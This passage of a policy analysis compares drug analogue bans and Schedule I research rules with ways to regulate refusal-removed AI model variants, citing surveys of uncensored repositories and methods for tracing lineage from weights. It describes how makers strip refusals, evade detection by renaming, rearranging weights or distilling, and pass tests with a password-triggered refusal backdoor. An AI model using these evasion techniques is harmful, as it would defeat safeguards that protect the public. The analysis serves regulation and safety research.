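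DEA continued to list individual substances after the family ban. Filter's *DEA Bans More Fentanyl Analogs, Months After Class-Wide Scheduling* reports that DEA permanently listed seven members of the family by name two months after the Act became law. This combination is sensible for any regulator because the family definition covers members immediately, and the most important ones are then listed by name. It would work even better if evaluating a member could also lead to its removal from the family ban.

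### Banning by effect

Britain went furthest with the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016, which ignores chemical structure. It covers any substance that can affect a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. That definition is broad enough to include coffee, so the Act exempts alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food and medicines. It also exempts drugs that the Misuse of Drugs Act already controls. Selling, making or importing a banned substance can bring up to seven years in prison, but possessing it for personal use is not an offence outside prisons and similar institutions.

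The main targets were "legal highs", which shops sold openly. Many contained synthetic cannabinoids, which act on the same receptors as cannabis. Each time ministers banned one version, makers changed the molecule. A ban based on a drug's effect removes the benefit of doing this, because any new version that produces the banned effect is already illegal.

The Act also shifts the argument to what counts as an effect. Before it came into force, ministers had to decide whether it covered poppers, liquids that people inhale for a brief rush. The government's scientific advisers concluded that poppers mainly widen blood vessels outside the brain and affect the mind only indirectly, so the government treated them as outside the Act. The exemption for medicines caused a separate dispute over nitrous oxide. Two prosecutions collapsed in 2017 because hospitals use the gas as an anaesthetic, but the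 Court of Appeal ruled later that year that canisters sold for getting high were not medicines.

It is hard to prove that an unfamiliar compound affects the brain. Prosecutors cannot ethically test it on volunteers, so the government's laboratories test whether it acts on the same receptors in cells as a known drug. The result is good evidence of an effect on the brain but reveals little about how strong or harmful that effect would be. The Act doesn't require proof of either, so a mild relaxant and a deadly opioid are equally illegal under it. Ministers still have to add the worst compounds to the older drug law if they want higher penalties.

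The Home Office reviewed the Act in 2018 and found that open sale had largely ended. In the first six months, officials counted 332 shops that had stopped selling the products. The share of adults in England and Wales who had used them in the past year fell from 0.7% in the year before the Act to 0.4% in the year after. But use was already falling before the Act, from 0.9% to 0.7% in a year, so that trend could explain part of the later drop.

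The review also found that street dealers had taken over much of the supply, and that use remained a serious problem among homeless people and prisoners. The evidence is strongest on shops, where the change was sudden and the law acted directly. It is much weaker on total harm, because the review had no similar country without the Act for comparison, and ministers moved many synthetic cannabinoids into Class B during the same period.

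For AI models, a ban based on effects would come closest to regulating variants by their measured misuse potential. It would also share the British Act's main difficulty, because no one can be sure whether the law applies until someone runs the tests.

### Whether makers moved to other drugs

All these methods aim to stop makers from escaping control by slightly changing a drug's chemistry, but makers can still escape with a larger change. The data only partly show whether bans on fentanyl's relatives reduced the supply of dangerous drugs or pushed makers toward drugs the bans didn't cover.

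GAO studied how often American police and border officers encountered fentanyl analogues between 2016 and 2019. Encounters with analogues that DEA had not listed by name fell after the 2018 order, by about 90% according to supporters of the HALT Fentanyl Act. Law enforcement officials attributed the drop to the order, which they said removed the incentive to invent new versions, but GAO did not determine the cause.

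Several other changes came at about the same time. The DEA was listing more fentanyl analogues by name, which may have moved some out of the count. In May 2019 China, then one of the two main sources, banned the whole family, using a slightly broader definition than the American one. Mexican traffickers were making large amounts of ordinary fentanyl, which left less reason to sell unusual versions of it. The order probably discouraged some makers, given how sharp the fall was, but we can't separate its effect from those of the other changes using these figures.

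Deaths also did not fall with the number of analogues, because preventing near-copies does little good when the original is cheap and easy to find. More than 50,000 Americans died from overdoses involving synthetic opioids in the year to July 2020, and fentanyl itself, which had been on the schedules since 1970, caused most of those deaths.

Nitazenes are the usual example of drug makers switching to a different chemical family. Swiss chemists developed these opioids in the 1950s, but no country approved them as medicines. Some are stronger than fentanyl. Their basic structure is different, so no definition built around fentanyl covers them. Laboratories began finding one of them, isotonitazene, in overdose deaths in 2019. The DEA listed it in an emergency order in 2020 and added seven other nitazenes in 2022. The European Union's drugs agency reported that six of the seven new opioids it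 detected in 2023 were nitazenes. Britain's National Crime Agency linked 333 deaths to them in 2024.

The timing fits the theory that the fentanyl bans caused the switch, since nitazenes spread soon after the United States and China banned the whole fentanyl family. Suppliers who could no longer sell one synthetic opioid had good reason to offer another. But most of Europe never had a large fentanyl market, so the bans alone can't easily explain the rise there. The Taliban's 2022 ban on growing opium poppies in Afghanistan, Europe's main source of heroin, may also have encouraged European dealers to look for substitutes. Nobody has shown how much each cause contributed.

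Lawmakers responded to nitazenes much as they had to fentanyl. Britain banned them as a family in January 2025. In the United States, the Analogue Act can cover some of them because etonitazene, an early nitazene, has long been in Schedule I. The Congressional Record's *Controlled Substances Act* lists a House bill from March 2026 that would schedule nitazenes permanently. International controls still list each substance by name. In *International Drug Scheduling* (2026), the FDA asked in February for comments on recommendations to control two more nitazenes.

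The EU drugs agency was monitoring more than 1,000 new substances by the end of 2024, and the UN's drugs office had recorded more than 1,200 worldwide by 2023. These totals can only rise, because they include drugs that have since vanished from the market, so yearly figures are more useful. In the EU, 47 substances appeared for the first time in 2024, compared with about 100 in each of 2014 and 2015. This suggests that makers now introduce fewer new drugs than they did a decade ago, but it doesn't show whether family bans, Chinese controls or falling demand caused the decline. A smaller number of new drugs can also still include deadlier ones.

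Dealers also switch drugs without a federal ban. Xylazine, the animal sedative that US officials have been slow to schedule, spread through the fentanyl supply from about 2020. According to GAO's 2026 study, medetomidine, an even more potent animal sedative, may now be replacing it. Some states had already restricted xylazine, which may have contributed, but price, supply and demand could explain the change just as well. So when a new drug appears after a ban, that is weak evidence that the ban caused it to appear.

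## Defining a restricted variant so that copies and rebuilds are covered

One entry on a drug schedule covers heroin from any laboratory, because the molecule is the same. But two people who separately remove the refusals from the same model will usually end up with different files, because small differences in method change the weights. A regulator must therefore decide what an entry on a list of restricted variants refers to, even before anyone tries to evade the restriction.

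Suppose the regulator lists one variant of a safety-trained release, made by removing its refusals. One person uploads the listed file under a new name, another compresses it, and another merges it with a different model. A fourth starts from the original release instead and removes the refusals independently. All four results may answer harmful requests about as readily as the listed variant. The table shows how five possible definitions would treat them. Descent has two rows because the law could trace it from the listed variant or from the original release.

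| Definition | Renamed copy | Compressed copy | Merge | Fresh rebuild | Innocent models it would cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File fingerprint | Yes | No | No | No | Almost none |
| Name or label | No | If the name survives | If the name survives | If the maker labels it | Harmless models with suggestive names |
| Descent from the listed variant | Yes | Yes | Usually | No | Later versions with refusals restored |
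| Descent from the original release | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes | Every ordinary adaptation of the original |
| Manner of alteration | Yes | Only if the law extends to copies | Only if the law extends to merges | Yes | Weak variants that add no danger |
| Measured behaviour | Yes | Usually | Depends on the blend | Usually | Base models and poorly protected releases |

### How many variants and copies there are

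To measure the supply, 10a Labs searched the largest public host for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It used 43 search terms that strongly suggest a model's refusals have been removed and 12 that suggest this only in context, including Chinese and Japanese words. It also collected everything that 15 prolific makers had published. It then used the AI model GPT-5 to sort the resulting 17,727 repositories, which are pages that hold a model's files.

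| GPT-5's classification | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Original refusal-removed variant | 3,471 |
| Repackaged copy | 8,164 |
| Merge | 547 |
| Dataset for harmful training | 178 |
| Irrelevant search result | 5,367 |

That is about 2.4 repackaged copies for each original, but popular variants have many more. Other people made roughly 1,800 copies of one maker's 192 originals, an average of more than nine per original.

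Making variants and copying them are mostly separate activities. At least 1,055 accounts published originals, and 61% of those accounts published only one, while three accounts made 52% of the copies. One of the three takes requests from users. Another has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, including 364 of these copies, so its owner may not know which of those models have had their refusals removed. A law that punished only knowing violations, as the Analogue Act does, might not cover an automated copier like that until someone had notified the owner.

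Output of new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338 after software automated the work. The software made roughly 54% of new originals in early 2026, which leaves about 155 a month made in other ways, well above 89. Automation explains most of the increase, but probably not all of it. The figure of 89 is also an average over 22 months, so output may already have been growing before the work was automated.

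These counts could be too high or too low. A keyword search misses any variant with an ordinary name and a blank description. Nobody checked GPT-5's sorting by hand, and 10a Labs did not measure its error rate. The survey counted repositories, so the same weights uploaded twice were counted twice. It also left out private collections and other hosts. The rise in output is more reliable than the totals, since most of these faults were present throughout the period.

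### File fingerprints and names

A file fingerprint is a short code that a computer calculates from a file's contents. Identical files have the same fingerprint, but changing a single weight produces a different one. The risk of a false match is negligible, so a match is excellent evidence that someone held the listed file, whatever its name. But compression changes nearly every number in the file, so the regulator would need a separate entry for each of the 8,164 repackaged copies, and anyone could then escape a new entry by changing one weight.

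A rule based on names would be easy to enforce but even easier to evade. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of how criminals use these models, describes a paid role-play service with over 14,000 active users that hid the origin of two refusal-removed models by giving them bland new names. When the researchers used only keywords to identify such models, they were right 74% of the time on a test set where guessing would have been right half the time.

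Identifying variants by name also produces false positives. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* included "roleplay" among its search terms, so some of the 8,608 repositories it found may hold ordinary storytelling models that still refuse dangerous requests. A legal rule based on names would make them less reliable, because makers could escape restrictions by not labelling their variants honestly. Many would stop labelling, and regulators and researchers would lose their easiest way of finding variants.

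### Inferring descent from public records

Makers often say which model they started from, but they don't have to. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites earlier research which found that more than 60% of the models on the largest host have no stated parent. Lin and colleagues tried to infer the missing parents.

The researchers collected 17,104 models and 1,309 datasets and mapped them as a network. A link could mean that one model was a compressed version of another, or that a model had been trained on a particular dataset. The researchers labelled 1,218 models as lacking safeguards and 1,218 as having them, and also labelled 171 datasets. They then trained software to label the rest using each item's description and its neighbours in the network. One model's page did not mention refusals but named a training dataset full of harmful answers, which suggested that the model lacked safeguards.

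The software identified 11,598 models as "uncensored". The researchers tested it by repeatedly hiding a fifth of their own labels and having it predict them. About 98.9% of the models it flagged in these tests were ones the researchers had labeled uncensored, and it found about 98.9% of the models with that label. An AI model that read each description separately was right only 85% of the time.

This test was easier than real enforcement would be. The researchers took their labels from the models' own pages, so the software mostly reproduced what makers had disclosed. A maker who wanted to avoid the law would disclose nothing or lie. The researchers also ran 84 of the flagged models on 55 harmful requests. These models complied 69% of the time, compared with 23% for 22 models with safeguards. That supports the method, but 84 is less than 1% of the models it flagged.

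The software wrongly flagged roughly 1% of safe models in the test. The largest host had about 2.9 million model repositories by July 2026, so at that rate a search of the whole host would wrongly flag up to 29,000 models. One model it did wrongly flag was a small safety-trained Llama model from Meta, whose page carried a standard warning about unpredictable answers. Inference from public records is good enough for choosing which models to examine, but not for punishing anyone.

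The figure of 11,598 also covers more than variants whose refusals were removed. It includes base models, because Lin and colleagues called any model without proper safeguards uncensored. The most downloaded model on their list, with nearly 20 million downloads, was Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model that the French company Mistral published without refusal training. A law using this definition would restrict a standard starting point for research and commercial products. About three-quarters of the 11,598 were compressed copies, which is broadly in line with what 10a Labs found.

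### Reading descent from the weights

A model's weights are better evidence of its origin than its page, because a maker can leave the page blank but has to share the weights to release a working open-weight model. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reads 100 to 300 megabytes from a model that might fill 15 gigabytes. It samples the same positions in every model and compares the results with samples from 37 well-known models. Further training usually moves each weight only slightly, so a descendant still resembles its parent. On one measure, where 1 is a perfect match, a compressed copy scored 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

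The tool picked the right parent for all 13 models in the main test and gave no false alarms in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. With a sample that small, the true rate of false alarms could still be nearly 3%.

The tool can also analyse merges, because each weight in a merged model is roughly a weighted average of the parents' weights. If a weight is 0.20 in one parent and 0.50 in the other, a blend of 60% of the first and 40% of the second gives 0.32. From hundreds of thousands of such weights, the tool can estimate the proportions. For one merge of three models, it estimated shares of 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%, and the maker had published 36%, 34% and 30%.

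A law could use this method to cover any merge that drew, say, a quarter or more of its weights from a listed variant. But the investigator has to suggest the possible parent models, and in this example two of them were so alike that the tool could not confirm that the model was a merge.

Comparing weights misses some descendants. The tool found no match for a model whose makers had expanded it from 32 layers to 48. A maker can also rearrange a model's weights so that it behaves the same but no longer matches its parent position by position. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, developed a comparison that still worked after this kind of rearrangement in their tests. On small models, it distinguished descendants from unrelated models without error. No comparison of weights can detect distillation, in which someone trains a separate model on a listed variant's answers, because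 the two models share no weights.

These tests will probably improve even if regulators don't ask for them. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) points out that a company paying an outside firm to adapt a model needs to check that the result descends from the model it specified.

A greater problem for a law is that a model's descent doesn't show whether it refuses. A fresh rebuild is made from the original model, so a rule covering the listed variant's descendants would miss it. A rule covering the original's descendants would include the rebuild, but also every version adapted for translation or medical records. Closely comparing the weights may not solve the problem either. Bin Adil and Aamir found that heavy compression changes weights about as much as light retraining does, so a compressed variant with refusals removed could be hard to tell from a compressed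 copy of the harmless original.

### How the maker altered it and how it behaves

The law could instead cover any model that someone had altered to remove its refusals, whatever its name or parent model. This definition would include rebuilds and exclude base models. If it listed particular methods, though, prosecutors would often struggle to prove which one a maker had used. 10a Labs found no sign of the method on the pages of 21% of the originals, and could identify only the general type of method for another 17%.

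A definition based on the maker's purpose would stay current when methods changed, but makers could deny the purpose, as sellers of "bath salts" did. It would also miss models that never had refusals to remove. Someone can train a base model into a helpful assistant without refusal training, and Lin and colleagues describe a model made in much this way. Users would notice little difference between such a model and one whose refusals had been removed.

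Testing behaviour avoids questions of method and purpose. The regulator asks the model a set of harmful requests and counts how many it answers. Lin and colleagues did this for models made in four ways and for the models they came from:

| How the maker produced the model | Compliance of the parent models | Compliance of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | 21% | 78% |
| Direct editing of the weights | 13% | 68% |
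| Merging | 62% | 66% |
| Compression | 72% | 68% |

Compression barely changed the models' behaviour, so a regulator could reasonably give a compressed copy the same status as its parent without testing it again. Merges are less predictable. A merge of two models that complied with 85% and 47% of the requests complied with 58%. If the legal threshold were 60%, merging the more compliant model with the other would have produced a model just below it.

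A fixed threshold would also cover some models that nobody had altered. One ordinary release in the Drexel survey complied with 39% of unsafe requests, so a threshold low enough to catch most diluted merges might also catch similar releases. Base models could fail the test for the same reason they appeared on Lin and colleagues' list. A maker could also get a variant through a standard test by training it to refuse until the user typed a password.

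A definition that uses both descent and behaviour works better than one that uses either alone. The regulator would list the original releases that are capable enough for their altered versions to matter. The law would then cover any descendant whose rate of complying with harmful requests was much higher than the listed release's, for example by 40 percentage points. If the release complied with 15% of such requests, a fresh rebuild at 75% and a merge at 58% would be covered, but a medical adaptation at 20% would not. The base model would fall outside the rule because the release descends from it.

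This definition still misses distilled models. It also misses assistants that someone has trained directly from the base model, unless the law treats the base model and the release as one family and exempts the developer's own published files. And it is lenient towards variants of poorly protected releases. If a release already complied with 39% of requests, a variant of it would not be covered until it complied with 79%. This leniency is easier to defend than it looks, because removing refusals adds less danger when there are fewer to remove.

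It would also cover some people who accidentally damaged a model's refusals while adapting it for harmless work. They should have a chance to repair or withdraw the model before facing any penalty.

### Whether listing variants one by one could keep up

The US agencies finished 84 full drug evaluations from 2020 through 2025, or 14 a year. At that rate, they would need 24 years to evaluate one month's 338 new originals. DEA acted on 208 substances over the same period, including those that skipped the full evaluation. At that rate, one month's originals would still take almost ten years. Copies would add to the backlog. Total uploads, including repackaged copies, ranged from 879 to 1,077 a month in early 2026, according to 10a Labs.

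Drug regulators move faster when they group similar substances. DEA's *Scheduling Actions* (2025), a chronological list of placements since 1971, has entries for 18 drugs in 2014. Fourteen were placed under temporary orders, ten of them on a single day. In October 1984, DEA put 21 sedatives related to Valium into Schedule IV on one day, about two months after proposing to do so. A definition that combined descent with behaviour would apply the same kind of class-wide control to models.

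Computers could handle the testing. Lin and colleagues allow at least ten minutes to install a model, so one machine could install a month's 338 originals in about 56 hours, though asking the questions would take longer. Comparing weights takes about two minutes per model, or 36 hours for 1,077 uploads. Lin and colleagues rejected testing every model on the host, which had 700,000 language models in June 2024. Installation alone would have taken one machine more than 13 years. A regulator would need to test only new descendants of the releases it had listed.

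Human decisions would be the bottleneck. If makers disputed the results for 5% of new originals, the regulator would face about 17 cases a month, more than the drug agencies evaluate in a year. An independent laboratory could settle most of those cases with a quick retest.

Reviewers could also start with the variants people actually use. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, variants from 20 accounts made up 86% of the recorded downloads, although the counts include repeated downloads by the same person.

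### Where the comparison with drugs weakens

Making a new drug analogue takes skill and a supply chain. A chemist has to choose a molecule and find the ingredients, and someone has to make and ship every batch. A ban can raise the cost of each step. The result is also uncertain, since a slightly different molecule may have no effect or kill the people who take it.

Rebuilding a variant involves little of this. For a small model it can take a few minutes, and in the National Public Radio story that WYSU republished, the security executive said a laptop costing about $400 was enough. The largest models cost more to rebuild, but even GLM-5.3 cost only about $1,200, and copies of the result are almost free. Because the maker starts from the same original, the rebuild will probably behave much like the variant it replaces, and the maker can offer it the same day. A drug maker who avoids a ban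 often has to sell something different.

A broad definition removes the legal advantage of rebuilding, but it can't make rebuilding difficult while the original remains available. It would mainly affect casual users. 10a Labs found that new applications built on these models began to multiply in mid-2025, as a service that made models easy to install was maturing and months before automated refusal removal arrived. The timing doesn't prove that easier installation caused the growth, but it suggests that covering repackaged copies would limit everyday use more than covering only the originals, which many people would find harder to run.

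## Access for researchers: delays under Schedule I and arrangements for AI models

A law that restricted model variants by descent and behaviour would also cover safety researchers' copies, so it would need a way for research to continue. Since 1970, US drug law has let scientists study heroin, LSD or any other Schedule I drug if they register with DEA. According to DEA, more than 590 researchers held these registrations in December 2017. But scientists have long complained that registration is slow and confusing, and Congress has twice tried to make it easier since 2022.

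### Registering to study a Schedule I drug

Suppose a psychiatrist at a university hospital wants to test psilocybin, the hallucinogen in magic mushrooms, on people with depression. The psychiatrist first writes a protocol, a plan stating who will take part, what doses they will get and how staff will keep them safe. The hospital's ethics committee has to approve the protocol, and the FDA has to allow the trial. Some states also require their own licence. The psychiatrist then applies to the DEA with the protocol, these approvals, details of the supplier and a plan for storing the drug.

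The DEA checks that the application is complete and sends it to the FDA, which judges the merit of the study and the researcher's qualifications. The FDA has already reviewed the trial once by then, as *Bridging the Regulatory Chasm in Investigator‐Initiated Human Subject Cannabis Research* points out. A DEA investigator also inspects the storage site and checks the backgrounds of the people who will handle the drug. Scientists who work only with animals or cells don't need the FDA's permission for a trial, but they still need the DEA registration.

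| Step | Who decides | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics approval | Hospital or university committee | Varies; some committees meet rarely |
| Permission for a human trial | FDA | 30 days, unless the FDA objects |
| State licence, where required | State agency | Varies |
| Completeness check | DEA | 7 days by regulation; median 5 |
| Scientific review for DEA | FDA | 21 days by regulation, or 30 for human studies; median 29 |
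| Whole federal review of a complete application | DEA | Median 56 days |
| Import permit, if the supplier is abroad | DEA | About 30 days |

The paperwork continues after approval. *Practical considerations in the establishment of psychedelic research programs* (Barnett, Vest and colleagues, 2024) describes the records a hospital must keep, including every dose, who gave it and each time someone opened the drug store. Only the registered researcher or a formal delegate can order the drug and sign for it. Hospital deliveries often come with little notice, so staff have to track the parcel online to make sure one of them is there to receive it.

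Doctors may keep Schedule I drugs in a strong locked cabinet, but the rules for other researchers are stricter. A safe for these drugs must weigh at least 750 pounds (340 kilograms) or be fixed to the floor or a wall, according to the R Street Institute (2023).

Researchers also have difficulty obtaining psychedelics lawfully. Few American companies have the DEA's permission to make them, so some researchers import them from Britain or Canada through a registered importer. Barnett and colleagues also warn that five states require an out-of-state supplier to get a local pharmacy licence, which can add several months.

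### How long researchers wait

The medians in the table come from a 2021 GAO study of fentanyl-related substances, which examined 28 applications from February 2018 to January 2020. DEA took between 19 and 216 days to decide them. Nineteen of the 28 were from researchers asking to change an existing registration, for example to add a substance. Those changes typically took longer than new registrations.

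The median of 56 days understates the wait because GAO counted from the day an application was complete. DEA officials said 70% of the applications they received in 2019 were incomplete at first, and accepted that the agency could explain its requirements better. Officials at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of medical research, told GAO that getting all the required approvals can take more than a year.

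Barnett and colleagues give a longer figure, one to two years or more, for the time between a finished protocol and the first dose. But that period includes work that similar trials of an unscheduled drug might also need, such as finding and fitting out a treatment room, which can take a year by itself. The delay that Schedule I causes probably lies between the two figures, and it depends heavily on how many steps a hospital can do at once. Some steps can't overlap, because DEA won't approve an application until the state has issued its licence. Yet Massachusetts asks for a DEA Schedule I number on its licence form. Barnett and colleagues advise researchers in that position to talk to both agencies.

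The registration fee was small, at $296 a year in 2023. Staff time is a larger burden, though big universities can spread it across many projects. One scientist told GAO that he had no Schedule I registration because his small institution could not manage the process and he couldn't do it alone.

Officials have made similar complaints. The National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA), part of NIH, told Congress that local DEA offices interpreted the requirements differently, according to Filter's *NIDA to Congress*. NIDA said in its 2021 testimony, *The Overdose Crisis*, that even experienced researchers reported difficulties. Marijuana Moment's *Top Federal Drug Official Personally Hesitates To Study Marijuana* reports that NIDA's director, Nora Volkow, said she was reluctant to study Schedule I drugs herself because the rules were so cumbersome.

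Much of this evidence is testimony from people who would benefit from lighter rules, and waiting times don't reflect the studies that scientists decided not to start. *Illegal Drugs Laws*, an essay by David Nutt, gives a more concrete British example of lost work. Nutt's project aimed to develop relatives of MDMA as a treatment for the uncontrolled movements that some people with Parkinson's disease have. After shops began selling similar compounds as legal highs, ministers banned the whole group, including the ones in the project. The work stopped because not every laboratory involved could afford a licence for Schedule 1, the strictest British tier. Nutt is a prominent critic of drug laws, but his example is specific and its cause is easy to follow.

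### The single source of research cannabis

From 1968 to 2021, nearly all the cannabis that American scientists could lawfully study came from one farm at the University of Mississippi, which grew it under a government contract. In 2001 Lyle Craker, a plant scientist at the University of Massachusetts, applied to grow cannabis for research. A DEA judge recommended approval in 2007, but the agency refused in 2009. The DEA invited other growers to apply in 2016 and took another five years to register the first of them.

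The farm's cannabis was generally weaker than what people bought in states where it was legal, and it came in fewer forms. Researchers could not give volunteers the products sold in dispensaries, so even a careful trial could end up testing a product that hardly anyone used. Filter reports that NIDA considered this restriction a public health concern.

AI researchers could end up in the same position. A law might give them a developer's helpful-only model while blocking access to the refusal-removed variants that fraudsters and hackers download. Researchers could use the approved model to measure what that developer's system can do, but they would learn little from it about how well the circulating variants work or how people alter them.

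### Funding, stigma and the history of psychedelics

Psychiatrists gave LSD and similar drugs to tens of thousands of patients in the 1950s and 1960s, and research then nearly stopped for decades. Scheduling is the usual explanation. *The Use of Psychedelics in the Treatment of Medical Conditions* says that strict controls stigmatised the field and discouraged scientists, but it also mentions another explanation, that researchers struggled to prove the drugs worked.

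The timing partly supports the rival view. Since 1962, Congress had required controlled studies for drug approval, and these are hard to run when patients can tell at once whether they have taken LSD or a placebo. The Swiss company Sandoz, which made LSD, stopped supplying it to American researchers in the mid-1960s, several years before Schedule I existed. Scheduling better explains why the research took so long to recover than why it declined.

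The recovery also shows that scientists can do a lot of work under Schedule I when they have money and institutional support. GAO's *Drug Control*, a 2024 report on psilocybin, includes the number of active research registrations:

| Fiscal year | Registrations covering psilocybin | All other Schedule I registrations |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 32 | 661 |
| 2020 | 65 | 767 |
| 2022 | 148 | 671 |
| 2023 (to March) | 181 | 661 |

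Registrations to study psilocybin increased more than fivefold while it remained in Schedule I. Other registrations rose for a time and then returned to exactly where they had started, so a general improvement in DEA's process probably doesn't explain the increase. Interest in psilocybin had grown, companies were hoping to sell it as a medicine, and the FDA had given two psilocybin programmes "breakthrough therapy" status, which speeds up the development of promising drugs for serious conditions. According to Barnett and colleagues, NIH did not directly fund modern research on psychedelics as treatments until 2021. They call funding arguably the most significant challenge for scientists who design their own psychedelic studies.

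Stigma is harder to measure, but Barnett and colleagues give examples. A lawyer delayed one trial's contract after wrongly concluding that researchers planned to drug people against their will. At another site, the ethics committee asked to review the music patients would hear, and was content with classical pieces but worried about the Grateful Dead. Some of this discomfort would exist under any law, but putting a drug in the strictest schedule probably makes it worse.

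Schedule I therefore seems to act more as a fixed burden on research than as a general barrier to it. Large hospitals with backers can manage that burden for a fashionable drug, but a small laboratory studying an obscure one often can't. Legalisation doesn't automatically remove it. When Canada legalised cannabis in 2018, researchers had to get a new licence, and the team behind *Feasibility of a Randomized, Interventional Pilot Clinical Study of Oral Cannabinoids* waited 11 months for theirs, although adults could by then buy the drug without a prescription.

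### Attempts to speed up research

The Medical Marijuana and Cannabidiol Research Expansion Act became law in December 2022. It covers marijuana and cannabidiol, a compound in the plant that does not cause a high. DEA has 60 days after receiving a researcher's complete application to approve it, ask for more information or begin the formal process of refusing it. Researchers can also make some changes to an approved study without applying again. The Act created a similar process for companies that want to grow or make these drugs for research.

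There is little evidence about whether the Act worked. GAO's registration figures end only four months after it became law and do not separate out marijuana. A later commentary led by the physician Raya Elfadel Kheirbek, covered by Marijuana Moment, still called for easier access to approved cannabis and more NIH funding, so the Act apparently left some problems unsolved.

The HALT Fentanyl Act of July 2025, which permanently banned fentanyl's chemical family, went further by letting some researchers notify DEA instead of asking permission. The notice lists the drug, the amount, what makes the study eligible and the state authorisation. A scientist already registered to study Schedule I or II drugs can start 30 days after sending it. If the scientist has no such registration, DEA must grant one or begin the process of refusing one within 45 days.

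This route is open only to studies that have the FDA's permission for a trial or are run or funded by the health, defence or veterans' departments. A charity-funded animal study would normally have to go through the old process, however safe it was.

The Act's other changes address many of the complaints GAO had heard. Colleagues at one institution can work under a single registration, which can also cover several buildings in the same city or county. Registered researchers no longer face an automatic new inspection when they add a drug from the same schedule or a less strict one. They can also make small quantities of the drug they are studying, although the Act does not define "small".

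Another provision protects studies that are under way when a drug enters Schedule I, but only if the researcher already has a Schedule I registration. The researcher has 90 days to apply and can continue unless DEA moves to refuse. The registration requirement could soon matter because in September 2026 DEA proposed putting five more psychedelics in Schedule I. SSDP's *DEA Schedule I Proposal Would Criminalize Compound With Breakthrough Therapy Status* (2026) reports that the proposal would cover a compound with breakthrough status for postpartum depression. A laboratory studying that compound without a Schedule I registration would have to get one before it could continue.

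The Act took effect immediately, but DEA did not explain how to use it. BrainFutures' *The HALT Fentanyl Act* (2026), a guide from a group that supports this research, says DEA missed the January 2026 deadline for issuing rules and had not told scientists where to send their notices. One researcher wrote to the Attorney General under the new procedure and also applied in the ordinary way as a precaution. The letter got no reply, and local DEA officers seemed largely unfamiliar with the law, according to SSDP's *U.S. Attorney General Misses Legal Deadline to Issue HALT Fentanyl Research Guidelines* (2026).

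In July, *One Year After the HALT Fentanyl Act, Scientists Are Still Waiting* (2026), by Students for Sensible Drug Policy (SSDP), reported that the rules had still not appeared. None of the titles in DEA's list of new rules and notices from July to 4 December 2026 concerns the Act's research provisions. The account of the unanswered letter comes from one member of SSDP, a campaign group, but the missed deadline is not in doubt, and a university's lawyers would have good reason to tell a scientist to wait.

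Religious groups seeking exemptions from DEA have faced similar delays. GAO found that 24 groups or individuals petitioned DEA between fiscal year 2016 and January 2024 to use a controlled drug in worship, and that DEA had granted none of the requests. One petitioner had waited almost eight years. Law360's *After Litigation, Ayahuasca Church Gets DEA Registration* reports that an Iowa church got a registration for ayahuasca, a hallucinogenic tea, in October 2026, only after years in court.

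Britain has made smaller changes. Researchers there need a Home Office licence to work with Schedule 1 drugs, even in hospitals that handle heroin every day without one. In 2019 ministers narrowed a definition of synthetic cannabinoids that had accidentally covered compounds in medical research. The Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs later recommended relaxing the licence rules for universities and hospitals, and in 2025 the government agreed to try exemptions for some of these institutions. An exemption by type of institution would remove the licence costs that stopped Nutt's project, if all its sites qualified.

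### Why safety researchers need models that do not refuse

Refusals can make a model seem less capable than it is. Suppose a model could correctly answer 60 of 100 questions about dangerous biology, but refuses 80 of the 100 at random. It answers 20 and gets about 12 right. A tester who saw only the score of 12% might conclude that the model could answer few of the questions, although it would score 60% if someone removed the refusals. Testers can try to jailbreak the model, but then a low score could mean either that the model can't answer the questions or that the jailbreak worked badly.

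Researchers also use models without refusals to simulate attackers. For example, to test whether a monitoring system catches an AI agent that tries to steal data, they need an agent that will make the attempt. Other studies compare a model before and after its refusals are removed, to learn where in the weights the refusals were and how a developer might make them harder to remove. These studies require the weights themselves, not just access through a company's website.

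Downloaded weights also let other teams repeat an experiment, because the file stays the same. Bengio and colleagues list transparency and reproducibility among the research benefits of open-weight models.

### Routes open to researchers

Researchers can currently get a model without refusals, or with fewer of them, in several ways.

| Route | Who qualifies | Who decides | How long it takes | What they may publish |
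|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public refusal-removed variant | Anyone | Nobody | Usually minutes or hours to download | Anything lawful |
| Helpful-only model for a government institute | Testers at institutes that have agreements with the developer | Developer and institute | No legal deadline; often tied to a release date | Usually a summary, without details that would help attackers |
| Vetted-user programme | Security professionals and life-science institutions that pass the developer's checks | Developer | No legal deadline; varies by programme | Depends on the programme's terms |
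| Evaluators inside Anthropic | Six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models | Anthropic and METR | By private agreement | Their own reports; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Evaluators inside OpenAI | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire | OpenAI and each organisation | By private agreement | Their own findings; OpenAI can redact confidential material and request delays |

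Public variants are by far the easiest to get. A doctoral student can download one immediately without telling anybody why, but may not know exactly how the maker altered the model or whether the alteration damaged it. Public variants also exist only for open-weight models, so researchers can't use them to learn what the strongest closed models would do without refusals.

Government institutes can get more access to those models. In September 2025 Anthropic said it had let Britain's AISI and America's CAISI test versions of its systems with full safeguards, with some and with none. Comparing the versions lets testers assess a model's capabilities separately from how well its safeguards restrict them. But developers grant this access voluntarily, so one that disliked an institute's findings could offer less next time. University teams have no comparable agreement.

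Vetted-user programmes are for people who want to use a model in their work rather than study it. OpenAI announced one for biology in August 2025, offering a less restricted version of GPT-5 to selected institutions in biodefence and the life sciences. OpenAI considers whether applicants have a legitimate use and adequate safety oversight. In February 2026 it started one for cybersecurity, in which individuals who verify their identity get fewer refusals on security work. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 is available on similar terms to vetted people and organisations.

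These programmes show that a company can vet users and relax its safeguards for one subject at a time. But the model stays on the company's servers, where the company can record what users ask. That may not bother a security tester, but it seriously limits a scientist who wants to examine the weights or who is investigating the company itself.

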